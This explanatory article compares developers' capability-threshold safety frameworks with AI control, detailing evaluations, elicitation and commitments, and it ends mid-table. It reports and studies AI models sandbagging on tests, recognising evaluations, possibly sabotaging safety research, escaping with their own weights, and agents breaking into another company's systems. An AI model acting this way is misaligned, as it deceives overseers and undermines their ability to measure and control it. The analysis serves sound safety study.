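# Capability-threshold frameworks and AI control compared

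## Two ways of deciding whether a dangerous model may be used

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must decide whether to keep training each new model, whether to let their own staff use it and whether to release it. Two approaches to managing the danger in these decisions have developed since 2023. In the first, a developer publishes a safety framework, a policy for severe risks from its models. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt, and the developer tests whether its models have reached them. In the second, called AI control, the developer assumes that a model may be pursuing aims nobody intended and adds safeguards that should prevent severe harm even if the model works against them.

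The two approaches differ widely in how they treat a coding model with wide access inside the company that built it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a case in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and other "agentic" work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own using tools. Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

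Anthropic can test what the model is able to do. Testers give it hard tasks in a closed setting, try to get its best performance (called elicitation), and compare the result with a threshold they wrote down beforehand. If the model cannot do the dangerous thing at all, its access to the company's systems matters much less.

Alternatively, Anthropic can ask what would happen if the model worked against the company. The threat it considered for Mythos Preview was that a model would use its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic would then need to know whether anybody would notice, and how much damage the model would have done by then. Testing the model alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends as much on the company's permissions, code review and monitoring as on the model. An engineer could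 change the answer by granting one more permission, without any change to the model.

### Misuse and misalignment, ability and tendency

When Anthropic announced the first safety framework in 2023, it separated two sources of catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people use a model to do harm, such as terrorists who want a biological weapon. This can happen even if the model is perfectly obedient. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself acts in ways its developer did not intend, though every user may be honest.

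The same ability can make a model dangerous both through misuse and through what the model does on its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave two examples in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), its post explaining the idea of such frameworks. The first was help with bioweapons, a plain case of misuse. The second was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR imagined rogue states or terrorist groups releasing such a system as an unusually flexible computer worm. But it also wanted strong security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it, partly because the model itself might steal them. A developer that tests for this ability learns something about both dangers but can't tell from the result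 alone which to prepare for.

Capability, what a model is able to do, also differs from propensity, what it tends to do. Anthropic assessed the two separately for Mythos Preview. On propensity, it did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, though it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, active obfuscation. It judged that this behavior did not much raise the risk of serious harm. On capability, it judged the model not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Both are Anthropic's judgments of its own product, and the one on propensity depends on the one on capability, because a model that could deceive its testers well enough would pass a test of propensity whatever its actual tendencies.

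A large part of both approaches' appeal is that neither has to trust a model's good tendencies. A misuse test assumes a malicious user and examines what that person could get out of the model, while control assumes that the model itself has bad intentions. Other parts of safety policy do consider propensity. METR acknowledged in 2023 that assurance of alignment might, in the longer run, partly substitute for security for self-replicating systems. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities.

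### Training, internal use and release

A developer can "halt" a model by stopping its training, by finishing the training but keeping the model from its own employees, or by letting employees use it (internal deployment) but never selling it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. As more people get access, it relies more on alignment and system-level controls.

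The company has both paused internal training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of 2026, Anthropic acted at an earlier stage of development. It postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Pre-training is the first long phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. There was not yet a model to test, so a capability threshold in the strict sense, a level that a finished or half-finished model reaches in an evaluation, could not have triggered the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the delay as a precaution to meet a higher standard of safety and security before training began.

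Outsiders see less of internal deployment than of any other stage, and the strongest model can be one that is deployed only internally. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covered a model that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intended for internal use only. A promise that takes effect only at release would never cover such a model. METR addressed this problem in 2023, saying that a developer that could not stop its users, "internal or external", from getting help with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying the model even in-house. According to Mathur, Amodei's proposals for legislation would require companies to assess the risks before training or internal deployment begins, and would let regulators block either.

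Companies' promises are patchier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, lists conditions for halting deployment separately from conditions for halting development. In its December 2025 edition, nine of twelve companies had deployment conditions and eight had development conditions, but only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, while Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions.

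### Safeguards against users and safeguards against the model

A developer worried about misuse builds safeguards against users. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks who gets access. Anthropic's page of updates to its framework (Anthropic, 2026) lists safeguards of this type that were planned in October 2024: access rules suited to the expected users, automatic filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring behind those filters, and a procedure for responding quickly when a user got past the safeguards.

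Safeguards against the model itself limit what it can access and do, and monitor its actions regardless of who instructed it. OpenAI, for example, restricts the privileges of models in training and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

Some measures guard against both malicious people and a misbehaving model. Monitoring can catch a malicious customer or a misbehaving model, though its designers need to know which they are looking for. Security around the weights can stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them and can also stop the model from escaping. Refusal training works through the model's own behaviour, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who assumes the model may be working against its developer. Outside filters and limits on permissions do not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way.

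Internal and external deployment both need safeguards against users and safeguards against the model. A misaligned model can do harm while working for a paying customer, and people close to the company can misuse a model as well as strangers can. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on the August Risk Report, describes a lapse in protection against misuse by people working for the company. Over eleven months, contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models ran without the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons.

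### Where the two approaches came from and how far they spread

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach and inspiring its policy. METR published its own explanation of the general idea a week after the policy took effect. In METR's account, a responsible scaling policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable. A good policy would also set out how the developer tests for early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can check that it keeps its commitments.

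Capability-threshold policies were attractive partly because people who feared catastrophe and people who thought it too early to worry could both support them, since development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. That argument holds only if the tests for those abilities are accurate. METR acknowledged this at the time and added that the science behind the tests was very new. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

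A year later the approach had a simpler name, "if-then commitments." The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gave their form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on how soon X will arrive. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed frameworks when Carnegie published the piece.

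The number of published frameworks then grew quickly to twelve and stopped. Sixteen companies had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the same figure. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no such framework by the end of 2025. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

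METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and none in those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. The thresholds most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR's table of the threats each framework covers lists misalignment or loss of control by name only for Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, although several other frameworks covered related abilities such as autonomous replication.

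The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how its practices line up with the Californian law and the EU code.

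AI control became a named research programme in December 2023 with work by Greenblatt and colleagues. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) summarises their stance as treating the model as an untrusted component that may be trying to subvert safety. By July 2026 Google DeepMind had its own plan for this kind of internal security, the *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), in which the company says it does not expect control to be sufficient alone. METR's count does not show how widely control has been adopted, because control is not among the nine elements METR compares. All twelve frameworks contain "deployment mitigations", but METR's definition of these concerns unauthorised use of a model's abilities, which makes them safeguards against users.

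### Why "which is better" needs unpacking

Each approach looks poor when judged against a danger it was never meant to address. If a chemist with bad intentions has access to a model that does whatever its user asks, the threat is the chemist, and a safeguard built to catch a disloyal model is aimed at the wrong party. If the coding model described at the beginning passes its tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its developer has no threshold for anything else, the developer still knows very little about whether the model could quietly falsify a safety experiment.

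The two approaches can often be used in sequence. A developer uses a threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, and control is one candidate for those safeguards when the danger comes from the model itself. The approaches conflict when a model has crossed a threshold and the developer can either stop or continue with controls in place. Which one someone prefers then depends on how much they trust the controls and whether the developer had really been prepared to stop.

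The two approaches can also substitute for each other as evidence. Anthropic's framework at the start of 2026 had a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, assessing what the model might do to the company without waiting for it to cross the threshold.

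## What a capability threshold is and how a crossing is judged

A capability threshold describes something a model could do in the world, or help a person do. Developers use test scores as evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold, but someone still has to argue that the scores show the model has or lacks that capability. This is partly why Anthropic had difficulty deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold.

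A threshold's definition also has to specify whom the model helps, what that help is compared with, and how much harm counts. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the previous year's models, a series of small improvements could lead to a very dangerous level without any one of them looking meaningful. The framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

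### How three companies set their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) divide the dangers differently from OpenAI. Google's framework applies to Google DeepMind's models. The table gives shortened definitions.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
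| Levels | Separate thresholds with no common scale | High: significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens a new route with no ready precedent | Critical Capability Level: heightened risk of severe harm if nothing mitigates it. Tracked Capability Level: significant risk at a lower level of ability |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; separately, a substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering cycle without people | Critical: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale. Tracked: help to the same actors, with significant but not severe harm. Both include radiological and nuclear threats |
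| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
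| AI research | Could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed | High: worth a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress; separately, can fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Critical, marked exploratory |
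| Misalignment | Heavily used models with wide access and some capacity for subterfuge | No threshold of its own | Tracked: stealth and situational awareness |

The companies disagree most about cybersecurity and manipulation. OpenAI's most serious designation of a model so far came under its cyber thresholds, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Google keeps a threshold for manipulation but describes research on it as nascent.

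Part of the difference comes from how a danger gets onto the list, which depends on what a company can measure as well as what it fears. OpenAI, for example, tracks an ability only if OpenAI can measure it and the harm is plausible, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that OpenAI can't measure can still become a "research category", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels for it. One such category is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

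None of the definitions in the table contains a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low and leaves open what evidence the argument should use. Anthropic acknowledges that, because of this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

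### One assessment, step by step

OpenAI's biological assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, shows how such assessments usually proceed. It starts with a threat model, which describes how someone could use the AI model to cause harm and what obstacles they would face. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one of the main obstacles for a novice is probably a lack of laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that experienced scientists use when an experiment goes wrong.

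Developers next run tests that stand in for the real danger. They can't ask a novice to build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so OpenAI asks the model questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It uses four such tests for the High threshold. Google calls its equivalents "early warning evaluations" and uses them to estimate how close a model is to a threshold.

The testers must then get the model to perform at its best, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined adversary could get from the model. It tests a version that very rarely refuses for safety reasons, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). If it planned to release the weights, it would also consider what outsiders could add through further training.

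Elicitation can decide the result of a capability test. On a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the 80% mark that OpenAI had taken from experts' answers. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of them wrong, but anyone relying on the raw score would have mistaken a trained reluctance to answer for ignorance.

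OpenAI compares each result with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests. For a test of 322 virology questions, OpenAI set it at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%, even without correcting for refusals. On a test of faulty laboratory protocols, the indicative threshold was 54%, and Astra scored only 45.37% after correcting for refusals.

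Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They may be based on expert opinion as well as scores.

Experts then make a judgement, because the scores are rarely conclusive. Two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that strong models now score so well that the results no longer distinguish levels of danger. OpenAI was considering retiring them. OpenAI can also order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies with human participants or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. It said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about Astra.

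The last step is to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can conclude that the model has crossed it, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research. The company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. For the Critical level, it ran a separate set of four tests, mainly on designing new biological agents, and concluded that Astra was below that level because it did not pass the mark on any of them.

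*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, faults the framework for including almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers must look to the documents published with each model. The criticism is fair because two companies could adopt the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions about one model if they chose different tests or put different effort into elicitation. Google concedes that its own assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

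### What an alert threshold changes

A hypothetical example shows why an early alarm is useful. A developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can solve 50% of the tasks in a test suite. Its new model solves 40%, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Three months later, outsiders find a better way to prompt the model and give it tools, which raises its score by 15 percentage points to 55%. Nobody has retrained the model, so anyone who knew these methods could have pushed it past the threshold from the day of release.

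If the developer also sets an alert threshold at 30%, the first result of 40% triggers it. Before release, the developer must then put more effort into elicitation, consult experts and prepare stronger safeguards in case the model turns out to be over the capability threshold. The alert alone doesn't require the developer to conclude that the model is dangerous.

The size of the buffer depends on two guesses, the later gain from elicitation (g) and the model's improvement before the next assessment (d). If the threshold is T, the alert can be no higher than T − g − d. Here, T − g is 35%, so an alert at 30% leaves five points for improvement, while an alert at 45% would be too high. If elicitation turned out to add 25 points instead of 15, even the 30% alert would miss a model that first scored 29% and ended up at 54%. The alert can also be a false alarm, as when a model scores 31% but the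 extra 15 points would take it only to 46%, below the 50% threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated capabilities was low. It also said that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer its policy required for a sixfold increase in scale, because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold with its methods. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model.

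Google may adjust its alert threshold in either direction. If progress is fast, it may change the threshold or test more often. If a model reaches the threshold but experts judge that it is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable, Google may update the threshold and continue. This is sensible when the first threshold was set too low, but the company that can change the threshold also employs the people who want to release the model.

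### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic worries that models able to do AI research could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangers on its list would arrive very quickly. Either of two conditions is enough to cross its current threshold.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities that is twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part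 of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration if it continued.

Anthropic illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. "Effective" scale then grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of this progress happen in one. Because the gains multiply, the increase is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications, 81 is twice as far from 1 as 9 is.

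Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet this condition, because doubling the input to research may not double progress. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because an earlier version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to be about either capabilities or researchers' productivity.

The two conditions are hard to check for different reasons. Testing whether models could replace an entire research staff means judging a whole organisation's work, including its choice of which problems to pursue. The pace of progress is easier to observe, but a doubling can be observed only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects, but its evidence is then a forecast. OpenAI's Critical threshold makes the same distinction explicitly, calling an AI research scientist of superhuman ability a "leading indicator"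 and a much faster rate of improvement a "lagging indicator". The lagging indicator requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's doubling is a smaller acceleration, although the two companies use different baselines.

In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed an older, lower research threshold, set at entry-level work. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level work, though Anthropic concedes in it that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible. Sceptics will think the company moved the line as its models came close to it. Anthropic's stated reason for the overall rewrite is that one developer acting alone cannot keep the whole industry's risk low. Even if one accepts that reason, the February assessment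 showed a weakness in this type of threshold, because a developer can find it hard to establish that a model is below the line well before it has good evidence that the model is above it.

### Whether severe harm needs the ability

A result below the threshold is reassuring only if severe harm requires the ability that the threshold describes. Google tries to make this true by definition. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each critical level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. If a model reaches none of its critical or tracked levels, Google considers the risk acceptable for further development and release. This is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that, until then, such limitations had given it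 confidence in all its models.

The argument is convincing in the case of a novice who wants a biological weapon. If the novice lacks laboratory skill and the model cannot supply it, the obstacle remains. The argument is less convincing where several moderate abilities combine. OpenAI's framework warns that High cyber ability, together with the ability to act for a long time without direction, could compromise the company's means of tracking and reducing every other risk. Setting a separate threshold for each ability can miss such a combination.

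Google's definition also covers only "foreseeable" routes to harm, so a route nobody has thought of has no threshold. Less severe harm can also occur before a model reaches a threshold, which is why Google added its Tracked levels in April 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI had placed any model at its Critical cyber level. The break-in was not a severe harm in OpenAI's sense, but it showed that models not classified as Critical can still attack a real company.

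For misalignment, a model's setting can matter as much as its abilities, so Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models includes how heavily people rely on a model and what it can access, as well as what it can do.

### Whether tests reveal the ability in time

The tests must also find a dangerous ability early enough for someone to act. OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber abilities in the summer of 2026 is the most informative case so far, because it ended in the company's first Critical designation.

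In February, OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The test results were days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". The determination came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

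In the weeks between, OpenAI gathered better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws, so the test could not measure how much further its ability extended. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, which is the presence of test material in a model's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it turned unknown flaws into working attacks.

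That is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't quite match the definition. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company's published examples cover only a few. Experts had to generalise from those examples to the many systems in the definition, and here their judgement led to more caution. Someone determined to release a model quickly could have used the same gap to argue that it had not crossed the threshold.

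OpenAI found the ability in time for the release, which began on 3 September with extra safeguards. The timing was worse for development, because the Critical level calls for safeguards while a model is still being developed, and Astra was already in use inside the company when the August results arrived. OpenAI had to pause internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. By then it was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

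The case also shows that much depends on what a company does while it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI tightened security as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, before it had made a determination. Anthropic had responded to its doubts about Opus 4.6 with the extra report on sabotage rather than stricter controls.

Google can judge a model's AI research ability by looking at how much its own models have accelerated its work, in addition to running tests, because it does not expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using models for AI research. With weapons and cyberattacks, outsiders may work much harder than a developer to get dangerous help out of a model, so the developer has to assume that its tests underestimate what they could achieve.

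### When the model may be holding back

Everything so far assumes that a model does its best when tested, but a model may sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms. In the invented case above, a model that could solve 40% of the tasks but sandbagged and solved only 20% would score below both the alert threshold and the real one, and the developer would see no reason to look further.

Sandbagging mostly weakens findings that a model is below a threshold. A model cannot ordinarily fake a working attack on a hardened browser, so sandbagging gives no reason to doubt Astra's Critical designation in cybersecurity. OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement are more open to doubt, because a low score could result from inability, poor elicitation or sandbagging.

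A low test score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model might be holding back. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is as likely as not to have the ability. Models without it always score low, and the test misses one in ten models that have it. After a low score, the chance that this model has the ability falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose that models with the ability would also hold back, undetected, 30% of the time. They would then score low in 37% of cases (30% from holding back, plus 7% from the test missing a tenth of the rest). After a low score, the chance that this model has the ability would then be about 27%.

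Nobody knows how often models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. In 2025, researchers testing OpenAI's o4-mini saw some evidence that the rate can change with training. In a single artificial setting, a version trained against covert behaviour sandbagged in none of 600 samples. After further training to improve its capabilities, it sandbagged in 14 of 600 (about 2%), and in many of those samples its written reasoning concerned how the test would be graded.

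In OpenAI's 2026 tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both lowered their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. This shows that the models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, but not how often they would do it unprompted. More worryingly, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The AI news outlet Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks.

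Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates a related problem. It does more damage to tests of propensity, which are meant to show how a model behaves when nothing seems to depend on its behaviour. A capability score can still be accurate, since a model can recognise a test and still try its hardest. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluates models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

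The rate depends heavily on the setting. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulated workplace, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still misbehaved less often than Sol after OpenAI removed the cases where either model mentioned a test. This only partly answers the objection, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

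OpenAI replies in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its evidence of Astra evading detection comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The first point is a good one, because the ability to sandbag doesn't prove a tendency to do it. The second relies on alignment tests, which evaluation awareness also weakens, so it can't fully restore confidence in the capability tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

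OpenAI's framework takes a more cautious approach to sandbagging. Testers who find it must either elicit performance in a way that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. The correction for refusals in the biology tests works similarly, but testers must set the upper bound for covert sandbagging by judgement because they cannot count it as they can refusals.

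Anthropic does not guarantee that it can keep the risk from misaligned models low, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For models at its AI research threshold, it recommends very high standards of evidence, including a careful analysis of whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence. It notes that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment.

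## What developers promise to do when a threshold is crossed

An if-then commitment is largely a promise about timing. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer will hold something back. What the developer agrees to hold back matters as much as where it puts the threshold.

Suppose a company finds in January that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that its filters will not be ready until March. If it promised only to delay external deployment, it can spend those two months training the model further and giving it to its own staff. If it also promised to delay internal deployment, the staff have to wait too. If it promised to pause training, it cannot make the model more capable in the meantime.

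Security for the model's weights is different because a developer can't postpone it. The weights exist as soon as the model does, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A developer that lacks adequate security can only improve it quickly, move the weights somewhere safer or delete them.

### What OpenAI and Google hold back

OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to have them during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its 2025 framework calls for halting further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra's safeguards for internal work included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model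 saved during training.

In OpenAI's framework, a threshold mostly determines the conditions of release, so a model that reaches the highest level can still be released. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model for offensive security work. It had rated the model Critical, the highest level, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. It planned to extend access to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work.

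The strength of that promise depends on how good the safeguards have to be. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". His objection is serious because OpenAI's own advisory group and leadership decide what counts as sufficient.

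Google's framework, by contrast, requires safeguards against misuse, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, only before external deployment. For its AI research levels it also covers high-risk internal use, since a model that can automate AI research could do great damage without leaving the company. The framework is weak against misuse by insiders, because a model that could help with biological weapons might need no misuse safeguards while only employees and contractors used it. At Anthropic, contractor chats went unfiltered for eleven months, which shows that insiders can end up with less protected access than customers.

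### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic once made the most demanding promise of the three. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised that it would train or deploy a model able to cause a catastrophe only if it had measures in place to hold the risks to an acceptable level. The policy grouped these measures into "AI Safety Levels", each with a deployment standard and a security standard. All of Anthropic's models had to meet level 2, and any model that crossed a threshold had to meet level 3 or higher.

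If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it activated level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

Anthropic required level 3 deployment and security safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. For a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it required level 3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. The argument could draw on monitoring and other safeguards, so this threshold could already lead to something like AI control.

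If the level 3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could adopt interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were impossible, it would withdraw the model, replace it with a weaker one and, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It expected such steps to be rare.

Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security, until that security was in place. Training could then continue even if the deployment safeguards were unfinished. The rule makes sense if the main danger during training is theft. It does less to address a model that misbehaves inside the company during training, which is the danger OpenAI was trying to contain in the summer of 2026.

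Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below.

In May 2025, eight days before it activated level 3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to withstand. It argued that a terrorist was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a deployed model than from stolen weights, and that the few employees able to steal them did not much change the risk. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but a company that relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it will struggle to convince outsiders that the standard constrained it.

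### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general promise with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains measures it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarizes both lists from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

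| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
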